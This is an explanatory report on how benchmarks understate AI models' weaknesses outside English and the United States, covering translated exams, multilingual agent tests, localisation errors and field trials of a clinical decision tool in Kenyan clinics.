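Replacing "the United States" with "Kenya" would make the question and its answer key unusable. Kenya has no GED, and it held no contested presidential election until 1992, so the statement about elections since 1980 would no longer make sense.

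A native question needs new content. Under Kenya's constitution, a candidate wins the presidency in the first round with more than half of all votes and at least a quarter of the votes in each of more than half of the 47 counties. A test writer could ask which of several conditions is not required, with a majority in the National Assembly as the right answer. This would test something Kenyan students learn. But it might be easier than the American question, so a difference between the two scores would no longer measure the effect of language alone. It would also test a written rule instead of voters' behaviour. A question about behaviour would need good Kenyan data on turnout.

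Asking both questions in both languages would separate the effect of language from that of content. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, used this kind of design and found that models do better when a question's culture matches its language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) similarly reports that asking in the local language improved access to local knowledge in 98% of the combinations tested, after the researchers separated out how well each model handled the language. In low-resource languages, however, a model's poor command of the language can cancel this benefit. A translated exam always pairs the new language with foreign content, so it can't detect the benefit.

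Translated tests can also miss progress. Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025) report in *BRoverbs*, a test of Brazilian proverbs, that when developers gave a model called Sabiá extra training on Portuguese text, it improved more on tasks originally written in Portuguese than on translated ones.

### SimpleQA and the Colombian towns

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. Its designers chose them partly because OpenAI's models struggled to answer them. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) checked which parts of the world the questions cover and what evidence supports the answers.

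Zahra and colleagues found that 362 of the test's questions (8.4%) were about the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 128 were about Colombia, and 117 of those asked when a town or municipality was founded. The researchers traced all 117, or 2.70% of the test, to one contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

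Counting the countries or regions covered would not reveal this problem. A model that memorised a list of Colombian founding dates could raise its score on Global South questions by up to 32 percentage points without learning anything about Africa or Asia, or anything else about Colombia.

The audit's other main finding is that every question "requires English-language archival verification". About 99% of OpenAI's source links lead to English pages, and 40% lead to English Wikipedia. Facts that people pass on by word of mouth, or that communities dispute, don't fit a test that needs one documented answer. However, the audit's own scores support a weaker claim. Zahra and colleagues rated the need for English evidence from 0 to 2 and gave every question a 1, meaning that the evidence is mainly in English but alternatives exist. For example, Spanish Wikipedia has pages on many of the Colombian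 towns.

Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that they created the rating scheme for this study and that other designers would get different results. Software rated all the questions, and two people independently rated only 52 of them. Even after the two discussed their disagreements, their agreement on English evidence was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On two of the six criteria, including how questions treat the Global South, they agreed less often than chance would predict. These problems don't affect the count of Colombian questions. But the audit didn't test any models, so it can't show how much a broader set of questions would change models' scores.

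### A test from Indian exams

*BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from Indian exams instead of adding to an American test. Its 74,166 questions come from more than 40 kinds of government and professional exam and cover farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Some come from state exams, which cover local crops and practices that national exams often omit.

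Average scores ranged from about 34% for some small models to 67% for Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model. Guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4o averaged 66%, with 76% in law but 60% in Ayurveda. Models generally did better in English than in Hindi. They also did better on subjects that are similar everywhere. Qwen3-235B scored almost 92% on agricultural biotechnology, while seed science was among the models' weakest areas overall.

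BhashaBench is also narrow. About 71% of its questions are in English and the rest are in Hindi, with none in India's other languages. Its questions come from exams people take to enter higher education or advance their careers, so the farming questions test what an agricultural officer should know. They may have little to do with what a farmer with two hectares would ask, or how she would ask it.

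The 2025 scores are also out of date, since GPT-4o was already more than a year old. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion of the June 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, lists newer results on similar tests. The model scored 92.9% on MILU, which uses questions from Indian exams, 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses regional exams from many countries, and 93.2% on Global MMLU, a translated American test. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the results suggest that the best models now answer local exam questions almost as well as translated American ones.

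### Questions that name no country

Exam questions usually make clear which country they are about, but people asking for help often don't. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested what models assume when the country is unclear. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the right answers for 49 places where people speak those languages.

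The translators had to avoid revealing the country. In Hebrew, for instance, they had to use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

The American answer is sometimes also the local one. Indonesia's drinking age is 21, the same as in the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtracted this overlap:

US bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected from overlap

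Across 32 models and 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for the Emirati model Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4, made by the American company xAI.

In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave the correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily. Another 6.5% were more harmful because they gave only the American answer. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

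Models also favoured some countries over others that share a language. Answers in French matched France more often than they should have, and matched Haiti, Congo and Mali less often. In general, the more speakers of a language a country had, the more often models gave that country's answer.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made the American bias worse, but made answers fairer among countries that share a language. Both effects arose because trained models tended to list several possible answers, often including an American one.

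Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity, but models still make some errors. Among models that answered more than 70% of these clearer questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes, though not necessarily a larger number, because they made fewer mistakes overall. The study has only 44 questions and no very low-resource languages, and its newest models date from late 2025. But it measures errors that a high exam score can hide, since a model that can correctly state Mali's emergency number may still give a user there the French one.

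### The gap between English and Yoruba

The strongest models now do almost as well on translated exams in some low-resource languages as they do in English. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80.3% of one set of questions correctly in English but only 27.3% in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives current Global MMLU results for the company's models, and an earlier version gives translated MMLU results for older ones. The table shows each score as a percentage of the same model's English score.

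| Language | Haiku 3.5 (older, small) | Opus 4 (older, large) | Haiku 5.5 (current, small) | Fable 5.2 (current, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The best model's shortfall in Yoruba has dropped from 21% to 1.5%. The two sets of tests used different settings, but Global MMLU took its Yoruba and Swahili questions from the same professional translation as the earlier test, so a change of translator can't explain the improvement.

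These percentages make poor results look better than they are. A model that scored 80% in English and guessed at random in Yoruba would get a quarter of the Yoruba answers right, which the table would show as 31% of its English score. Anthropic also ran the current models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. The developer of a cheap phone app might not be able to afford that.

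A new native test shows the same difference between large and small models. For *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) used school curricula and textbooks to write 135 questions in Swahili for Kenya and 137 in English for the United Kingdom. The questions cover what teachers need to know to teach young children to read. Frontier models scored above 90% in both languages. The two best models with under 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 92% and 73% in English, but only 52% and 41% in Swahili. Models small enough to run on phones and tablets averaged 47% in English and 24% in Swahili. A school with a poor internet connection might have to rely on such models, so the frontier scores would greatly overstate the accuracy its pupils would get.

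Larger gaps also remain when models have to do more than choose an answer. *M-GATE* (2026) scores the quality of models' translations from 0 to 1. Between the oldest and newest models, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated text through a series of languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 75 on a group of African and South American ones. The next-best model on that group scored 44.

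The model that scores highest in English may not be the one whose score drops least in another language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in different languages and compared their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score with English evidence and the largest drop in other languages.

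## Agents given office tasks in languages other than English

A small loss of accuracy in a language other than English could matter much more in office work than on an exam, because an office task takes many steps and an exam question needs only one answer. On translated exams, the best model's Swahili score is 99% of its English score. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent gets each step of an office task right 99% of the time in English and 98% of the time in Swahili, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Over ten steps, it would succeed 90% of the time in English and 82% in Swahili.

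### A simulated phone in eleven languages

The most detailed measurement of this loss is Meta's *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), which builds on GAIA2, an English benchmark. In GAIA2, an agent works on an invented person's simulated phone, which has email, calendar, contacts and shopping apps full of made-up data. In one task, the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email it to a broker.

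The 640 tasks divide equally among four abilities. In search tasks, the agent finds information in the apps, and in execution tasks, it carries out a series of actions. Adaptability tasks change partway through. Ambiguity tasks contain an unclear or contradictory request, and the agent should notice the problem and ask about it.

Gemma 4, a Google model, translated the tasks and the phone's contents into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. If the task and the calendar used different translations of an event's name, the agent would search for a name that wasn't there. The team therefore listed recurring terms and had Gemma translate each one the same way everywhere.

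Software compares the agent's changes with a list of correct ones, and a model judge grades free text such as emails. To check the judge, the team translated attempts that people had already graded in English. Translation changed few of the judge's verdicts. On the 153 attempts that depended on the judge, its agreement with the human grades ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement.

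The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 87.5%.

| Model | Pass@3, English | Pass@3, average of ten other languages | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
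| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 lost about 3 points in Spanish and 13 in Japanese. The weakest Qwen model completed 28% of the tasks in Hindi, half its English rate.

Pass@3 is also a generous measure, because someone who asks an agent to send an email usually gives it one attempt. Claude's drop is larger on stricter measures.

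| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | Ten other languages | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| Average success rate per attempt | 71.3% | 57.3% | 14.0 |
| All three attempts succeed | 57.4% | 39.9% | 17.5 |

### Where the extra failures occur

For three of the models, Caciolai and colleagues recorded the first check that each failed attempt did not pass. Failures over a wrong number or category, such as a wrong email count or average price, were about as common in other languages as in English, differing by a third of a point or less. Almost all the extra failures in other languages came from agents making the wrong number of changes in the apps (up 5 to 11 points) or writing messages that the judge rejected (up 3 to 6 points).

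The check on the number of changes is strict, so some of the extra failures are harmless. For example, if an agent leaves a guest off a calendar event, then deletes the event and recreates it correctly, it fails for making too many changes.

In Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, the same name can appear on the phone in both local and Latin script. Claude often searched for only one form, sometimes after noting both in its reasoning. The team estimates that these careless searches lower pass@3 by about two points, roughly half the difference between these languages and ones like Spanish and Indonesian.

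Larger models did not close the gap between English and other languages. The team tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and measured the average success rate per attempt. The smallest gap was 7.5 points, and the strongest model had the largest, at 12.7. The gap in points overstates the problem, because success rates rose in every language. In other languages, the weakest model's success rate was 55% of its English rate, and the strongest model's was 60%.

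Raising Claude's reasoning effort from high to the next setting also helped little, reducing its average pass@3 drop in Italian, Japanese and Turkish from 9.2 points to 7.8. The drop disappeared on adaptability tasks but was still 12 points on execution tasks.

### Dividing the gap between agent, translation and grading

An agent can also fail because the test is faulty. Caciolai and colleagues estimated how often this happened to Claude Opus 4.7. They took tasks that Claude had completed in English but failed at least once in another language, and excluded attempts that had crashed. For a sample of the rest, a diagnostic model compared the failed attempt with a successful English one. It attributed the failure to the translation if the translated text had changed what the agent should do, to the grading if the agent had acted correctly but was still marked as failing, and otherwise to the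 agent.

A bad translation tends to spoil every attempt at a task, while an agent's mistake may spoil only one. The team therefore analysed the tasks Claude never completed in the other language separately from those it sometimes completed, then weighted each group by its actual number of failed attempts.

| Failed attempts at tasks Claude had completed in English | Agent | Translation | Grading |
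|---|---|---|---|
| Never completed in the other language | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Sometimes completed in the other language | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Both groups, weighted | 55% | 35% | 10% |

The weighted figures imply that about 48% of the failed attempts were on tasks that were never completed. The agent's share of failures was 33% on those tasks and 75% on the rest, which gives 55% overall (0.48 × 33 + 0.52 × 75). Five human reviewers agreed with the diagnostic model on 128 of 140 failures overall, but on only 15 of 22 in Japanese.

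By these shares, 5.5 points of a 10-point gap would come from the agent, 3.5 from translation and 1 from grading, so perfect translation and grading would reduce the gap to 5.5 points. This is approximate because the shares come from one model and vary by language. The agent's share was 77% in Turkish and 40% in Italian, though both figures rest on small samples. Its overall share also has a margin of about five points either way.

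The shares also fit pass@3 poorly because they are based on failed attempts, and a failed attempt doesn't lower pass@3 if another attempt at the same task succeeds. Only tasks that fail on every attempt lower it, and translation caused most of those failures. The agent could therefore account for as little as about 3 points of a 10-point pass@3 gap. The shares are better suited to the success rate per attempt, where they attribute almost 8 points of Claude's 14-point gap to the agent.

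Some failures are also hard to classify. In one task, the user says "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, Claude noticed that the user had mentioned only one contact, asked which to delete and deleted neither. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles, and their nouns don't have to show whether they are singular or plural. The translated request could therefore mean one contact or several, and Claude deleted both.

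The linguists who traced this failure classified it as a translation defect. That is debatable, because a Japanese speaker might well phrase the request this way, and a careful assistant would check before deleting two contacts. In one of the clearer cases, a search for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", the translation turned event titles into job titles, so the agent searched for the wrong thing.

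### WorldBench: separate tasks for each setting

Writing new tasks for each country avoids translation errors. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight combinations of language and place. People wrote 80 tasks for each combination, and a model generated more in the same language. Reviewers born and still living in the country then corrected or rejected tasks, leaving 200 per combination.

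Each task involves an invented person with a folder of files. In one task, Giulia, who runs the office of an engineering practice in Bologna, asks the agent to mark a building case as expired in this year's register. Her folder also contains an old copy of the register. The agent marked the case in the old copy first and then in the right one. It did what Giulia asked but failed the task because it also damaged another file.

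Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models. It completed 59.3% of the tasks, but only 49.2% without altering other files. None of the models came from Anthropic, and the newer of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5, was about a year old.

| Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| English, United Kingdom | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Spanish | 49.9% | 47.0% |
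| Italian | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| French | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Portuguese | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| German | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| Chinese | 38.6% | 43.5% |

Almost every model scored highest in English, and most scored lowest in Chinese. Scores for the Chinese-made Qwen models dropped less in Chinese, and the smallest Qwen model did as well in Chinese as in American English. A developer's training data therefore seems to affect which languages its models do better or worse in.

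Ranaldi and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to language alone. The settings have similar mixes of topics and task lengths, but no task appears in more than one setting, so the Chinese tasks may be harder regardless of language.

Local conventions account for some of the gap. The team inspected 400 failures and found that using the wrong country's conventions, such as American date order in an Italian document, caused 7% of failures in English, 21% in other languages and 27% in Chinese. In one French task, the agent must email the sum as "42,56" euros, and "42.56" would fail. A decimal point can cause trouble in a French spreadsheet, but a colleague reading an email would understand it, so a more lenient grader would find a smaller gap.

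WorldBench covers only seven languages, six of which originated in western Europe. It has no tasks in Hindi, Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili. It has one Spanish setting, although Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries. All the tasks are office work, such as accounts, scheduling and correspondence.

### What localisation changes

Localisation means adapting a test to a place as well as translating it. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) adapted an English benchmark in which an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They made versions in Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, changing one part of the test at a time to see which mattered.

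| What the team put into the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 62% |
| The conversation with the customer | 61% |
| The descriptions of the agent's tools | 55% (two models instead of three) |
| Conversation, tools, company rules and records | 51% |

Changing only the conversation to Thai lowered the success rate by one point. A Thai hotel chain that runs on English booking software might therefore see little drop in an agent's performance. A phone company with Thai rules and records could see a much larger drop, since the success rate on the fully Thai version was 45%.

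Faulty translation may explain part of that loss. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) made a more careful Japanese version of the same benchmark. They replaced American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones, converted dollars to yen and had experts review the text. For comparison, they also made another Japanese version using the SEATauBench method.

With that method, customers gave their names in Japanese script, but the database kept them in English, so the agent couldn't find their records. Some tools had Japanese descriptions but accepted only English input. Faults in the test caused each of two strong models to fail about 55 of 342 attempts at the shop's tasks. In J-tau, such faults caused four failures for one model and six for the other.

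In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), who work for the translation company LILT, measured the effect of correcting a machine translation. They had linguists revise 165 research tasks in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. In one task, the right answer was "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, but it had been machine-translated into the Arabic for a lion cub, which no agent could have given as its answer by solving the task.

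The corrections raised scores by 10.9 to 32.7 points and closed 36% to 87% of the gap with English, depending on the model and language. The remaining gaps ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic. LILT has a commercial interest in showing that machine translation needs human correction. The linguists also replaced some American content with local content, which may have made some tasks easier or harder. Even so, an uncorrected translation can make an agent look much worse than it is.

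### Does capability carry over between languages?

The argument for relying on English tests is that capability is general. Finding an invoice, comparing two dates and choosing an app are the same work in any language. A model could learn these skills once, from all its training text, and use a particular language only to understand the request and write the reply. English results would then predict results in other languages, and the coverage error from testing only in English would be small.

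If this is right, tasks that are hard in English should also be hard in other languages. Meta's results fit this prediction well. All seven models did best on search, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguity, both in English and on average in the other ten languages. The models also ranked in the same order, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 swapped places. Claude's average in the other languages was higher than any other model's score in English.

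SEATauBench has an apparent counterexample. Of the different kinds of task, Qwen3-235B scored highest on the shop's tasks in English (59%) but lowest on them in the fully localised versions (25%). However, the same translation method damaged the shop's tasks most in Japanese, so the reversal may have little to do with the model.

The argument also predicts similar success rates, but the evidence supports this prediction less well. Claude's success rate per attempt fell by 14 points in Meta's test, and the agent caused more than half of the failures behind that drop. Newer models show a similar pattern. *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted 699 tasks from four benchmarks into 22 languages besides the source language. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts in languages with plenty of digital text, such as English and Spanish, and 44.8% in low-resource languages, such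 as Burmese and Tamil. The other four models lost between 6 and 10 points. The translations were also somewhat worse in low-resource languages, which may explain part of the drop.

Puzzles leave less room for translation errors. Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, built theirs from a few sentences that native speakers had checked, with codes such as A1234 in place of names. In one puzzle, the model must rank players from the results of a tournament. As the team lengthened the puzzles, accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero in every language, but it often fell sooner in other languages than in English, especially in Tamil and Telugu. A test that is too easy can therefore miss a real difference in reliability, which may be one reason exam scores look so similar across languages.

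Strong models can also have almost no gap between languages on agent tasks that are easy for them. In J-tau, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 completed 98.2% of the phone company's tasks in both Japanese and English. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% in Japanese.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument, in which models can use the same skills in many languages but use them less reliably outside English when a task is near the limit of their ability. English scores are a good guide to which kinds of task will be hard for an agent in other languages, but not to how often it will succeed.

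This conclusion may not hold for every language. Meta's ten languages and BabelArena's 23 include none native to sub-Saharan Africa. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adapted football ticket purchases to local settings, but only in six European languages. LILT (2026) had native speakers write 300 coding tasks in ten languages, and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 63.1%. That score alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from language.

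### Choosing an agent from English scores

A firm that chooses an agent by its English scores could pick the wrong one. Suppose a Japanese phone company is choosing between two OpenAI models for customer support. Yano and colleagues tested both models on a phone company's support tasks in English and Japanese.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | 90.9% |

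gpt-oss-120b scores 26 points lower in Japanese than in English. Part of a drop like this may be easy to fix, because an instruction about output format made some models, notably Kimi K3, send Japanese customers computer-formatted text instead of ordinary sentences.

Smaller differences between models can also disappear in other languages. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.5 points in English. In the corrected versions, the two tied in German and Gemini led in the other four languages. With only 165 tasks, most of those leads could be due to chance, but a buyer would have no good reason to pay more for the model that led in English.

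Even the English scores can be wrong. The original customer service benchmark left out attempts in which the model kept sending empty replies. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, therefore scored 98.7% on the phone company's tasks in English. When Yano and colleagues counted empty replies as failures, its score fell to 52.0%.

A firm that picked the right model could still plan for too few failures if it relied on English results. Claude Opus 4.7's success rates per attempt imply about 29 failures per 100 tasks in English and 43 per 100 in other languages. A manager who used the English figure to decide how many people should check and redo the agent's work would need about 50% more people than planned.

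The firm could also underestimate its fees. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing. On one set of service tasks, Kuang and colleagues found that agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English. Where wages are low, the extra cost could cancel the savings, as in the GDPval example.

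An English trial might also miss the most harmful mistakes. In Meta's test, Claude asked before deleting a contact in English, but in Japanese it would have deleted both contacts. A manager who saw only the English result might decide that deletions didn't need human approval. A better trial would use the firm's own records and requests in the language its staff use, with several attempts at each task. Fifty tasks wouldn't separate two models that are a few points apart, but they would probably reveal a 26-point difference.

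## Medical tests and AI use in African clinics

Researchers have tested health care AI unusually thoroughly in poorer countries. They have collected exam questions from African medical schools and run trials in Kenya and Nigeria, the largest with thousands of patients. Readers can therefore compare models' scores on medical tests with what happened when clinics used the models.

### HealthBench's doctors and rubrics

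In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer questions about health. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations with patients, relatives or health workers. OpenAI recruited 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries and spoke 49 languages between them. The number of languages the doctors spoke doesn't show how much of the test is in languages other than English.

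Each conversation has a rubric, a list of things that a good reply should include or avoid. The doctors wrote most of the items and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then decides which items a reply meets. The score is:

score = points earned / most points a reply could earn

Suppose a rubric about a feverish child gives 8 points for advising a visit to a health worker that day and 4 for asking the child's age, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that advises the visit but recommends aspirin scores (8 − 6) / 12, or 17%. In OpenAI's first results, its o3 model averaged 60% and the older GPT-4o 32%.

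Recruiting doctors from 60 countries makes it more likely that someone will notice when a model recommends a drug that local pharmacies don't stock. About a fifth of the conversations also test whether models adapt to local diseases and resources. But 262 doctors across 60 countries average only four or five per country, which is too few to represent both a teaching hospital in the capital and a rural clinic.

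A panel of doctors also leaves out many people who provide care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma. Clinical officers may ask a model questions a doctor would not think of, and may need more help with the answers.

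### The same fever in Ohio and western Kenya

Suppose a mother writes that her four-year-old has had a fever for two days but is drinking well and has no other symptoms. If they live in Ohio, a good reply would suggest fluids and paracetamol, and a visit to the doctor if the fever lasts another day or the child gets worse. Most such fevers there come from viruses that clear up on their own, and malaria is extremely rare in children who haven't travelled.

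Near Lake Victoria in western Kenya, malaria is common and can kill a young child within days. A young child with a fever there needs a malaria test the same day, and immediate treatment if it is positive. If 300 of every 1,000 such children had malaria (an invented figure), following the American advice would delay treatment for all 300.

Other advice could be medically sound but useless. A model might suggest a blood count and a urine culture to a health worker whose clinic has no laboratory. She needs to know what to do with a thermometer, a box of rapid malaria tests and the drugs on her shelf.

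Unless the conversation states where the child lives, a reply's score could depend on which doctor wrote the rubric. A doctor in Ohio might take points away for sending the child for a malaria test that a Kenyan doctor might require.

Treating Africa as a single setting would also cause mistakes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.6% of patients at two clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, had malaria, although health workers had planned to test 54% for it. The study ran from late January to May, mostly in the dry season. A model that predicted malaria in every African patient with a fever would often be wrong there.

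### Questions from African medical schools

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 health questions in English from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools. About 10,000 are ones a patient might ask, and most of the rest are exam questions. The team told the clinicians who contributed exam questions to use African sources and avoid material for the US licensing exam.

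The questions come from 16 countries, but these include the Philippines, the United States and Australia. About half of the questions come from Nigeria. The main comparison with American questions uses 3,910 multiple-choice questions from experts in five African countries, three-quarters of them from Ghana and Nigeria.

| Model | American licensing questions | African expert questions |
|---|---|---|
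| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% |

Across the 29 models tested on both sets of questions, scores were only about two points lower on the African questions, and eight models did better on them. The gap may come from the format, since most of the African questions have five possible answers and the American ones have four. A model that answers half the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 60% with five.

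The extra answer option explains less than one point of GPT-4o's nine-point drop. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from Western medical data. But the American questions had been public for years, so the strongest models may also have seen some of them in training. The team found it counter-intuitive that models did better on questions that mentioned African places, most of them written by trainees, than on the expert questions.

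Differences between African countries are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 87% on Kenyan questions and 70% on South African ones, but all 54 South African questions were about children's medicine, a weak subject for most models.

AfriMed-QA is therefore little evidence that models know much less about African medicine than American medicine. But its exam questions supply the symptoms and test results that a health worker has to get from the patient.

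### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers provide most of the care. It built a tool called AI Consult that checks their notes during each visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes the decision. Penda used GPT-4o, which had scored 32% on HealthBench, because it was good enough and could respond fast enough during a visit.

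*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool at 15 clinics. The team came from Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the tool from January to April 2025. Clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 of the visits studied, and those without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

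| Type of error | Share of visits without AI | Share of visits with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The paper reports the reductions, and the approximate shares of visits are calculated from its figures for errors avoided. Even with AI, about half the visits had a treatment error. The doctors judged errors from written notes, and two doctors agreed on whether a visit contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings.

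The study found no clear benefit to patients. In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Visits also took longer with AI (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it).

### Local guidelines and staff training

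AI Consult needed a lot of adapting to local conditions. Penda's instructions to the model described the diseases common in Kenya, the clinics' own procedures and Kenyan treatment guidelines. Staff feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do. Some clinicians still wanted closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines on conditions such as meningitis, and more advice based on drugs available locally.

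During the first month, clinicians often left the problems behind red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed staff at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how their responses to alerts compared with others'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

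Korom and colleagues credit this active support for much of the improvement. But Penda also made the tool faster and changed its instructions during the first month, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed. The study also didn't test a version without local guidelines. Still, the same model had a larger effect once Penda had adapted the tool and trained its staff, which a benchmark of the model alone couldn't have predicted.

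Penda had already improved its care without a language model. In 2019 and 2020, it introduced simple computer reminders for common conditions, along with other quality measures. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%. Language models can cover many more conditions, but a clinic with neither system should compare AI with cheap reminders as well as with its current care.

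### Better notes and similar outcomes

The strongest field evidence from 2026 comes from a later trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu and colleagues, mostly researchers from outside Penda, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

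A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

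The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It found that AI improved the notes and that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI. But AI made no clear difference to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether people with high blood pressure got a diagnosis.

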